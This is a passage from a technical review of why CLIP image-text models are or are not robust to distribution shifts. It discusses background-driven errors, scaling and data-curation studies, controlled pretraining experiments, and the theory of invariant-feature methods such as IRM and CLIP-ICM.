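Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure how many of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal come from the background. Their method groups an image's patches into clusters with similar embeddings, so that water might form one cluster and a bird another. It then blocks the model's attention to each cluster in turn and records how much the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. These drops give a map of the regions that support the prediction. If the map of a wrong prediction overlaps mainly with the background, the error counts as background-driven. For the other errors, Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the predicted and true classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do. If so, the error counts as a fine-grained confusion.

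A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. About 60% of all its mistakes were fine-grained confusions. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of its mistakes on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones, so they affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. They account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates.

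That figure is probably too low, because Agarwal and colleagues' method measures only what supports the predicted class, while the decision depends on the difference between two classes' scores. Suppose a model labels a polar bear on grass "brown bear" but would have answered correctly on snow. Most of the similarity to "brown bear" may still come from the animal, with the grass adding just enough to change the answer. The method would count this as a fine-grained confusion, even though the background caused the mistake.

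The method also showed that CLIP's correct answers can depend on the background, which accuracy alone does not reveal. For example, CLIP labelled one photograph of a water ouzel correctly because of the water around the bird.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that CounterAnimal's groups differ in more than background. Flamingos in the water and flamingos in the sky, for example, have very different poses. They therefore built COVAR, a test set in which they varied one factor at a time. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 altered versions of each, with changes such as a different scale or viewpoint, a flip or a rotation, bringing the total to 396,000 images.

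Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points. Some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. Part of the drop may come from the editing itself, since the original photographs are real and the edited ones are synthetic. The table gives results for five of the 18 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested. The last two columns show the share of each model's errors that were background-driven.

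| Model | Accuracy, new background | Accuracy, scale also changed | Background-driven, new background | Background-driven, scale also changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 32.6% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP 2 SO/14, WebLI | 63.3% | 36.9% | 25.3% | 42.3% |
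| CLIP ViT-H/14 (378 pixels), DFN-5B | 65.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

Changing the scale lowered every model's accuracy by more than 20 points and raised the share of background-driven errors. A new viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much but mostly didn't raise that share. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy fell to 26.1% and the share of background-driven errors was 16.8%. So CLIP models are sensitive to both scale and viewpoint. But Agarwal and colleagues did not measure how much scale and viewpoint differ between CounterAnimal's easy and hard groups, so their results don't show how much each contributes to the drop there.

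A more accurate model can still depend more on the background. The SigLIP 2 model in the table made fewer mistakes overall than OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on the images with new backgrounds, but it made mistakes caused by the background on about 9% of these images, compared with 7% for the ViT-B/16.

Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that models trained on filtered data rely less on backgrounds, but their figures barely support this. Among ViT-L/14 models with 224-pixel inputs, the background-driven share on images with new backgrounds ranges only from 15.7% to 17.1% across four training sets. Among ViT-B/32 models, the one trained on the filtered DataComp-1B has a share of 23.6%, compared with 14.0% for OpenAI's.

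### The study of 194 models

Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models from 16 families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. They computed rank correlations between the models' properties and their scores. A rank correlation is 1 if a higher value of one quantity always goes with a higher value of the other, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

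| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The correlation of 0.05 between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy depends on the prompts. With the 80 templates from the ImageNet tests, it rose to 0.19, still far below the 0.49 for data size.

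Larger models often also have newer designs and better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differ only in size. They found 11 sets of such models, which gave 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on the worst group of CelebA and 4.2 points lower on the worst group of UrbanCars. The larger model scored higher in 25 of the 26 pairs on ImageNet, but in only 12 on UrbanCars, where it scored lower in 13 and tied in one.

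The average loss of 4.2 points is weak evidence that scaling does harm. It comes entirely from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models, whose nine comparisons average −14.9 points. The other 17 average +1.5. The standard deviation across all 26 comparisons is about 24 points, so the average would have a standard error of nearly five points even if the comparisons were independent, which they are not, because a group with three model sizes contributes three overlapping pairs.

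Some of the swings are too erratic to be an effect of size. Among models trained on MetaCLIP 2's data, the larger one was 6 points better on UrbanCars with 224-pixel images and 46 points worse with 378-pixel images. A general preference for one type of car could produce such swings, because a small change in the text similarities would flip the predictions for many images of one class. The weakest models, trained on 13 million unfiltered web images, probably have such a preference. They score 21.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars, where guessing would get 50%, but their 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet makes it unlikely that they recognise objects such as traffic lights well enough for those to cause the errors.

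Sarridis and colleagues found that the quality of the training data had a larger effect. Models trained on the filtered collection DFNDR-2B average 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, while those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B average 54.1%. The researchers attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone.

The comparison doesn't isolate curation, because the models trained on the two collections also differ in other ways. DFNDR-2B adds "dataset reinforcement" to the filtering used for DFN-2B, and it was introduced together with MobileCLIP2, a separate family of models. Models trained on DFN-2B, which is filtered but not reinforced, average only 62.8%, almost the same as the 62.2% for the loosely filtered LAION-2B.

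DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B allow a closer comparison because DataComp-1B is a filtered version of CommonPool-1B's source. Models trained on either dataset average 62.0% on UrbanCars, but those trained on DataComp-1B score higher on ImageNet (77.3% versus 54.0%) and on the worst group of CelebA (81.1% versus 52.7%). Sarridis and colleagues also compared datasets within seven groups of similar architectures and report that curated and larger datasets tended to give better results, though the effect varied with the architecture.

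### Model size and data size

On CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues found that larger models do better and that more data alone does not help. Sarridis and colleagues found almost the opposite on UrbanCars, where training data size predicted accuracy and parameter count did not.

The measurements of how data size affects robustness agree more closely than the conclusions drawn from them. Training a ViT-L/14 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M reduces its CounterAnimal drop from 17.6 to 16.0 points. On UrbanCars, average worst-group accuracy is 60.3% for models trained on LAION-400M and 62.2% for those trained on LAION-2B. For models trained on the unfiltered CommonPool, it falls from 62.0% with one billion images to 60.8% with 12.8 billion. These averages cover different mixtures of models, but they show no large benefit from adding more of the same kind of data to an already large collection.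 Much of the correlation of 0.41 may come from models trained on very small collections, which Wang and colleagues left out of their main comparison.

The link between model size and accuracy seems to depend on the number of misleading features. Sarridis and colleagues divided the UrbanCars images by which spurious features conflict with the car. The correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.52 with no conflict, 0.49 when only the background was misleading, 0.25 when only the second object was misleading, and 0.16 when both were. CounterAnimal's groups differ in background, and both studies found that larger models tend to do better when only the background is misleading.

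The tests also require different skills. CounterAnimal has 1,000 possible answers, so a model that is better at telling species apart gains accuracy in both the easy and hard groups. UrbanCars has only two answers, and its score is the lowest of eight accuracies, so one weak group determines the result. Three models trained on LAION-2B appear in both studies:

| Model | ImageNet | CounterAnimal, hard | CounterAnimal, drop | UrbanCars worst group |
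|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 75.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.9% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 48.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 80.1% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 78.4% |

The largest model is the best on every measure, but the middle one is 24 points worse than the smallest on UrbanCars, so whether size appears to help or hurt there depends on which two models are compared.

The accuracy drop from CounterAnimal's easy groups to its hard groups also exaggerates the benefit of model size, because drops tend to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop is 20.0 points for the ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for the ViT-bigG/14. The improvement is much smaller in terms of odds, since moving from the easy to the hard groups divides the odds of a correct answer by 2.4 for the ViT-B/16 and by 2.1 for the ViT-bigG/14. Wang and colleagues report that larger models also have higher effective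 robustness on CounterAnimal, so some benefit remains after allowing for accuracy. But the larger models' main advantage is that they recognise more animals on any background.

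## Controlled pretraining experiments on where the robustness comes from

OpenAI's CLIP trained on far more images than an ordinary ImageNet classifier, from other sources, with captions instead of class labels and with a different loss. Any of these differences could explain why it does better on sketches than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. Comparing released models can't show which one does, because developers who change the training data usually change other things too, and OpenAI has not released its training images. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch, changing one factor and keeping the rest the same. This is expensive, so the models are small and train on far fewer images than the billions used for the largest released models.

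### Five possible causes

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the source of its images, the training captions, the test-time text prompts, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out size without a new experiment, because earlier tests had shown that the amount of training data changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness (its accuracy under distribution shift beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts).

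To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed photographs with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so they retrieved the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written there. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, and for 94% of them the text contains the class name. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions, and trained the same encoder on the class labels of the same images. On most shifts, both kinds of model fell roughly on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. The best caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch.

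Half a million captions may be too few to learn much about language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the training with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

They also ran the reverse experiment, removing most of the language from training on YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP is robust. They started with an image encoder trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no text and learns similar embeddings for two altered copies of the same image. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective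 robustness was similar to CLIP's. The captions still supplied the class labels, but the model had no text encoder.

Prompts and the contrastive loss made little difference to robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different templates and class names, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because guessing is equally inaccurate on every test set. Three image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness.

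The remaining explanation was the source of the images, and Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training distribution. Their experiments are better evidence that the distribution matters than that its diversity does, because replacing ImageNet with YFCC changes many properties of the images at once, and they did not vary diversity separately. A web collection might help because its photographs show objects in more varied settings, or because it contains sketches.

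### Removing the images closest to the test sets

Web collections can contain the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They measured similarity between images as the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

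This correlation doesn't show that the close matches cause the high accuracy, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and better represented on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the close matches and trained again. They began with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every training image x that was closer:

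s(x, t) > max over ImageNet images i of s(i, t)

where s is the similarity. If the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketched guitar has a similarity of 0.6 (an invented value), every image above 0.6 goes. After this pruning, the nearest training image to each test image is no closer than it is for a model trained on ImageNet.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
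|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned against all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

A model trained on ImageNet with 68.3% accuracy there would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model trained on the data pruned against ImageNet-Sketch scored 44.8%, so it kept about 31 of the original 36 points of effective robustness. Near copies of the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches.

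The pruning matched the two training sets on the distance from each test image to the nearest training image, but not on how many training images were nearly as close. For ImageNet-Sketch, the pruned data still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to some test sketch was at least 90% of the cut-off, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also point out that sketches of other animals and objects stayed in the training data. The model could therefore still learn what sketches look like without the sketches most similar to the test images.

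### Training on natural images only

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed an entire style of image from the training data. To do this, they sorted LAION-200M into natural images, which keep the fine texture of real objects, and renditions such as drawings, paintings and graphics, where the texture is flat or simplified. They labelled 19,000 images by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest, setting thresholds so that 98% of the images assigned to each class were correct on a validation set. They left out images that did not clearly belong to either class, which gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Using the same classifiers, they also found that the earlier pruning had left more than 11 million renditions in the data.

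They then trained about 28 CLIP models with the ViT-B/32 encoder, which took about 8,000 GPU hours. The table shows average accuracies for models trained on sets of the same size, about 57 million images each. Many standard test sets mix styles (ImageNet-R contains some photographs, for example), so they measured these accuracies on cleaned versions.

| Training data | Natural test images | Renditions |
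|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition test sets, models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate as models trained on the same number of random LAION images, but they were no less accurate on natural images. This ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would close the gap, although nobody has tested this with billions.

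Effective robustness split in the same way. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the model trained on natural images was much closer to the ImageNet models than to a CLIP model trained on unfiltered data. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, it was as robust as the models trained on unfiltered LAION. So drawings in the training data explain much of CLIP's robustness to drawings, but not its robustness to unusual photographs, which matters more for recognizing a cow on a beach. Robustness to unusual photographs must come from some other property of the web images, which this experiment does not identify.

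Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in each subset. People draw some things more often than they photograph them, so the models could have done worse on drawings because they had seen too few photographs of the tested objects, rather than because they handle drawings poorly. This is unlikely to account for a loss of more than 20 points, because the models recognised natural images of largely the same classes as well as before.

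The results of the two removals are compatible because CLIP needs to have seen drawings in training, but not ones that closely resemble the test sketches. It may learn from sketches of cats how sketching changes an object's appearance, learn from photographs what dogs look like, and combine the two when it sees a sketched dog. Photographs do contribute, since models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

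### Controlled mixtures of styles and classes

Combining a known style with a known class in this way is called compositional generalisation. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested it by choosing which combinations a model trained on. They started with captioned photographs, mostly from ImageNet-Captions, and added images from DomainNet, which has the same classes in photographs and five other styles. They kept the training sets comparable in size and tested on the same held-out classes in one style. The table gives the results for sketches.

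| Training data besides photographs | Accuracy on the held-out sketch classes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, sketches that include the held-out classes | 44.3% |

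Training on the four other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points without using any of DomainNet's sketches, so a varied mixture let the model generalise to an unseen style. The choice of styles also mattered, since some helped a lot and others slightly lowered accuracy. The model still scored 14 points below one trained on sketches of the tested classes. The corresponding gap on clipart was 9 points.

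Training on sketches of some classes did not improve accuracy on sketches of the others, and may have hurt it slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If all the training sketches show cats and guitars, the model may learn that a sketch is probably a cat or a guitar. Both are possible answers in the test, so it can wrongly label a sketched dog as one of them. To check this, they replaced the sketches with ones from ImageNet-Sketch whose classes do not occur in DomainNet and so could not be wrong answers in the test. Accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points. The replacement sketches come from a different collection, so some of the gain may be due to their drawing style or variety.

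The shortcut turns style into a spurious feature. When people collect only a few classes from a new setting, the data can therefore lead a model to rely on that setting's peculiarities.

Kempf and colleagues also trained supervised classifiers on similar mixtures and found that they too became more robust with more styles, but CLIP did consistently better. They suggest, citing other work, that richer captions are responsible. Fang and colleagues had found no such advantage for captions on ImageNet-Captions alone. In both studies, changing the images had a large effect. Captions may add some robustness when the training data contain several styles.

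These experiments were small, with base datasets of roughly 0.5 to 10 million images, and they used template captions for the DomainNet images. The pattern held for three base datasets, other image encoders and the SigLIP loss. Kempf and colleagues suggest that it may also explain why pruning LAION had only a modest effect, since the pruned data resemble the mixture with many styles and sketches of other objects, but they say this needs more analysis.

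### Shared features inside the model

Quickdraw's doodles were an exception. A model trained on doodles of some classes, along with all the other styles, recognised 50.7% of the doodles from those classes but only 1.7% of the doodles from the held-out classes, which it had seen only in other styles.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of them named the style, as in "a quickdraw of a dog", and the embeddings of the doodles were separate from those of other images. When every caption left out the style, the doodles' embeddings mixed much better with the rest, but accuracy on the held-out classes was 0.7%, which was no improvement.

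They then looked at earlier layers of the image encoder. For each class, they compared the internal representations of doodles with those of the other styles, and identified the neurons that most affected the prediction. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with the other styles than those styles shared with each other. On a measure that also includes the connections between neurons, the similarity was 0.218 between doodles and the other styles, and 0.268 among the other styles. The model seems to process doodles partly through separate neurons and connections, which work for the doodled classes in its training data but aren't linked to what it learned about dogs from photographs.

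Models that generalised better also shared more features across styles in their final embeddings. Adding other styles to the training data increased the overlap between the most important features of different styles by about 7 percentage points for clipart and 4 for sketches. Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires this sharing, but the training mixture could have produced both the sharing and the better generalisation.

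A similar difficulty affects attempts to recognise a robust model from its embeddings. Crabbé and colleagues looked for outlier features, which are components of the embedding that are much larger than the others. For each image they computed the kurtosis of the embedding h,

K = (1/d) · Σᵢ [(hᵢ − μ) / σ]⁴

where d is the number of components, and μ and σ are their mean and standard deviation. Normally distributed components give a kurtosis of about 3. In an embedding with 512 such components, making just one of them 30 standard deviations large raises it to about 200.

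Most of the robust zero-shot CLIP models had kurtosis far above 3, while the supervised ImageNet models and the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions stayed close to 3. When Crabbé and colleagues gradually moved a model's weights from the zero-shot version to one fine-tuned on ImageNet, kurtosis and effective robustness fell together. But the models they compared also differ in their training data, which could cause both the outlier features and the robustness. The fine-tuned models are another reason to doubt that outlier features cause robustness, because they had none but kept a significant part of their robustness. High kurtosis may be a useful sign of robustness when the training data are unknown, but there is no reason to expect that adding outlier features would make a model more robust.

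Crabbé and colleagues also counted the distinct concepts that each model's features encode. Robust CLIP models encoded many, but so did the non-robust models trained on ImageNet-Captions. The researchers suspect that captions add concepts to the features whether or not the model becomes robust. An embedding can therefore hold a lot of information about an image without supporting accurate classification under shift.

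### What further training adds

Most DomainBed results for CLIP come from models trained further on some of the domains. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examines how much of this accuracy was already there after pretraining. It compares two scores for each test image, both computed before the further training. The first is the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. The second, the alignment score, is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the text embedding of its correct class.

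A test image's similarity to a pretraining image only weakly predicted whether the model would classify it correctly after further training. Alignment was a much better predictor, with accuracy almost zero at low alignment and close to perfect at high alignment. This fits the pruning results, where a close match in the training data mattered less than one might expect.

The paper then splits the five datasets by alignment into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" parts. These names are a little misleading, because the split depends on how well the model learned an image's label, not on whether similar images were in the training data. On the well-aligned part, the methods sometimes beat a model trained on the test domain. All of them did poorly on the other part, where the newer *CLIPood* was slightly worse than a combination of older methods. Some images with very low alignment scores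 may be mislabeled, in which case no method should get them right. Still, much of the apparent progress on DomainBed seems to consist of preserving what the model had already learned in pretraining.

### Limits on corrections after training

A correction that leaves the encoders unchanged is even more limited by what the model learned in pretraining than further training is. If the pretrained image encoder gives a doodled dog and a doodled cat the same embedding, no projection or change to the prompts can separate them. Corrections to internal activations can use information that later layers discard, but only if the trained network extracted it.

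How much a correction could help therefore depends on the kind of failure. On camera-trap photographs, linear probes trained at the test location did far better than the zero-shot classifier, so the embeddings contain information that a correction could use. For doodles of held-out classes, the differences in earlier layers suggest that the problem starts before the final embedding, in which case projecting that embedding can do little.

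In the caption experiment on doodles, removing the style from the captions brought the embeddings of different styles closer together but did not improve accuracy. Projecting out a style direction also aims to bring these embeddings together, so closeness alone is not good evidence that such a correction works. Two environments can overlap in the embedding space while images of dogs from one lie among images of cats from the other.

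## Theory of prediction from invariant features

Overlapping embeddings are not enough for a correction to work. The features it keeps must also predict the label in the same way in every environment. In symbols, a feature z is invariant across a set of environments if

Pᵉ(y | z) is the same for every environment e in the set

The feature itself may be common in one environment and rare in another.

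### A two-feature example

Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, each equally often. The classifier sees two numbers, one for the animal's outline and one for the ground:

z₁ = y + noise

z₂ = b·y + noise

The noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The number b measures how strongly the ground is linked to the label, and it depends on the environment. The probability of a cow given the outline alone is 1 / (1 + e^(−2z₁)) for every value of b, so z₁ is invariant. The probability given both features is 1 / (1 + e^(−2(z₁ + b·z₂))), which changes with b.

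If b = 1 in training, the best classifier predicts "cow" when z₁ + z₂ is positive. Its accuracy in an environment with strength b is Φ((1 + b)/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A classifier that uses only the outline has accuracy Φ(1) in every environment.

| b in the test environment | Accuracy with z₁ + z₂ | Accuracy with z₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
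| 0.6 | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| −2 | 24.0% | 84.1% |

The two classifiers tie at b = √2 − 1, about 0.41. Under milder shifts, dropping the spurious feature lowers accuracy by up to eight points.

The safest classifier depends on which environments can occur. If b never falls below 0.6, a classifier that gives the ground a weight of 0.6 is right at least 87.8% of the time in every environment, so its worst-case accuracy is higher than that of the outline alone. Among linear rules, using the outline (z₁) alone gives the highest worst-case accuracy only if the link can disappear or take either sign.

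### Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016, a statistical method based on the invariance condition. The method tests every subset of the measured variables and accepts a subset if the label's distribution given those variables looks the same in all environments. It returns the variables that belong to every accepted subset. If the environments do not directly affect the label and some further assumptions hold, these variables are causes of the label, with a stated level of confidence.

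Suppose the training environments in the example have b = 1 and b = 0.6. The method accepts the subset {z₁}, but it also accepts the empty subset, because half the animals are cows in both environments. The two subsets share no variables, so the method returns none. This is correct if the goal is to find the causes of the label, since being a cow causes the outline and not the reverse, but it doesn't provide a classifier. The method also needs measured variables to choose from, and single pixels are poor candidates.

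Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization to learn the features as well. A function ψ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ as the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ ψ) over w and ψ, such that w minimises Rᵉ(· ∘ ψ) in every training environment e

The constraint requires a single classifier to be the best one for these features in each environment. With logistic loss and a flexible enough classifier w, the best classifier reproduces Pᵉ(y | ψ(x)), so the constraint amounts to the invariance condition. If w must be linear, the constraint is weaker.

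The objective works on the two-feature example, leaving only the outline, z₁. For a combined feature c₁z₁ + c₂z₂, the best multiplier in an environment is 2(c₁ + c₂b) / (c₁² + c₂²), which is the same for b = 1 and b = 0.6 only if c₂ = 0. The objective also rules out using the two features separately, because the best weight on z₂ is 2b, which varies between environments.

A nested optimisation problem is hard to solve when the model is a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty for each environment equal to the squared derivative of Rᵉ(w · ψ) with respect to w. The penalty is zero when scaling the predictions up or down slightly would not reduce the loss in that environment.

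### When invariant risk minimization fails

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that the objective can select spurious features. They studied normally distributed features similar to those in the example. For linear models, they proved that, except in degenerate cases, the method keeps only invariant features if there are more training environments than spurious features. With fewer environments, a representation that depends on spurious features can satisfy the constraint with a lower training loss than the invariant one, so the method selects it instead.

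One more spurious feature is enough to produce this failure in the example. Let z₃ be the brightness of the sky, and let the strengths of ground and sky be 1 and 0.5 in one training environment and 0.5 and 1 in the other. Each feature is unstable, but their sum z₂ + z₃ has mean 1.5·y and variance 2 in both environments, so it looks invariant. A classifier that combines the outline with this sum is 92.8% accurate in both, compared with 84.1% for the outline alone. In a new environment where both strengths are −1, its accuracy falls to 36.6%.

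DomainBed datasets usually have four domains. Holding one out for testing leaves three for training, so the linear guarantee covers at most two spurious features, but sketches, photographs and paintings surely differ in more than two ways.

For nonlinear models, more training environments don't necessarily help. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses the invariant features where the training data are dense and behaves like an ordinary classifier elsewhere. Almost no training examples fall in the remaining regions, so the penalty there is tiny. A test environment far from the training data falls mostly in those regions, so the predictor is no more robust there than the ordinary classifier. The method can therefore fail under the large shifts it was meant to handle.

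### Unchanged features and stable label relations

Corrections for CLIP mostly rely on invariant pairs, such as a photograph and an altered copy of it, rather than on comparisons of labelled data between environments. A pair shows which features the alteration leaves unchanged, but not whether those features predict the label equally well in every environment.

Suppose the alteration changes the outline z₁ but not the ground z₂. A procedure that keeps the unchanged features then keeps the ground. The resulting classifier has 84.1% accuracy in training, the same as a classifier that uses the outline, but 15.9% when b = −1.

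Real image augmentations have this weakness. Song and colleagues make their image pairs with colour jitter, greyscale conversion, blur, inversion, rotation and a few changes of tone. None of these replaces a meadow with a beach, so both images in a pair keep much of what identifies the meadow. But the augmentations do change colour, even though white fur is a good and fairly stable way to tell polar bears from brown bears.

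Their text pairs come closer to changing the background. GPT-4o describes each training image, then rewrites the description to keep the features relevant to the classes and change everything else. GPT-4o's choice of which features are invariant may often be right, but it is based on general knowledge about animals and scenery, not on how the labels relate to the features in the environments being studied.

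### CLIP-ICM's causal model

Song and colleagues justify their method, CLIP-ICM (Invariant Causal Mechanism of CLIP), in three steps. They begin with a causal model in which two groups of hidden factors produce each image. The label influences both the invariant factors z_inv and the variant factors z_var, but the environment influences only z_var. For a bird, z_inv might be the shapes of its wings and beak, and z_var might include the colour of its feathers, which looks different by day and by night.

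In their first result, Song and colleagues claim that P(y | do(x)), for an image x, differs between environments, while P(y | do(z_inv)) does not. Here do(·) means setting a variable by intervention. In their proof, the difference comes from P(z_var | x), the distribution of the variant factors given the image. But they also assume that different factors always produce different images, which means the image determines z_var and this distribution can't differ between environments.

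The probability of the label given the factors does change. In the two-feature example, an image with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 shows a cow with probability 88% if b = 1 and 12% if b = −1. A classifier using both kinds of factor can therefore break under shift, as the published proof concludes, but the proof gives the wrong reason.

A more consequential assumption is that the environment does not affect the label. By Bayes' rule, P(y | z_inv) is proportional to P(z_inv | y)·P(y), so it stays the same only if each class has the same frequency in every environment. Camera-trap data violate this assumption because different species pass different cameras. If nine in ten animals at a new location are cows, the outline classifier is still right 84.1% of the time, but the best rule based on the same outline is right 93.0%. The outline would then no longer be invariant under the definition, even though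 cows look the same as before.

### Recovering the factors from CLIP embeddings

The second step is to show that a CLIP embedding is a linear mixture of the hidden factors. Song and colleagues compare the real model with an ideal one whose image embedding is the vector of true factors z. They assume that both assign the same relative probabilities to captions. Taking logarithms for two captions a and b gives

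(t_a − t_b) · ẑ = (t*_a − t*_b) · z

where ẑ is the CLIP embedding of the image, t_a and t_b are CLIP's text embeddings, and the starred vectors are the ideal model's. For an embedding with D components, D such equations with independent text differences can be solved for ẑ, which gives ẑ = Az for some invertible matrix A. Inverting A and keeping only the rows that produce the invariant factors yields a matrix A_inv with z_inv = A_inv ẑ.

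The algebra is correct, and earlier work on other models contains similar results. It is less clear how closely real CLIP models match the ideal. Song and colleagues argue that CLIP's strong performance suggests that the condition holds in practice. But zero-shot CLIP classifies only about a third of camera-trap photographs correctly, and Song and colleagues need the result most for these images.

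The captions must also contain information about every factor. If no caption mentions whether a cow faces left or right, the two models can agree on all captions even if the direction can't be recovered from the embedding.

The linear relation can also be at best approximate for the embeddings that CLIP compares, because they all have length one. If Az had length one for every image, then fixing all the factors but one would leave a quadratic equation for the last, which has at most two solutions. The brightness of a scene, for example, could not vary gradually while everything else stayed the same.

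In the third step, invariant pairs identify A_inv. If two images have the same invariant factors, then

A_inv (ẑ₁ − ẑ₂) = 0

With enough pairs for the differences to cover every direction in which z_var can vary, one can find those directions and remove them. A matrix of zeros also satisfies the equation, so Song and colleagues add a term to their objective that favours keeping as much of the embedding as possible.

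Even perfect pairs determine the invariant factors only up to an invertible linear map. A linear probe trained on the result can adjust its weights to compensate, but the zero-shot rule has no weights to adjust, and such a map generally changes its cosine similarities. The theory therefore supports using the projection with a linear probe more strongly than using it with zero-shot classification.

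### The theorem on worst-case risk

Song and colleagues define the risk of a classifier under shift as its error rate in the worst environment. Their main theorem states that a classifier using only z_inv has a strictly lower worst-case risk than one using both kinds of factor, provided that

I(z_inv; z) > c for some constant c > 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and z is the full vector of factors.

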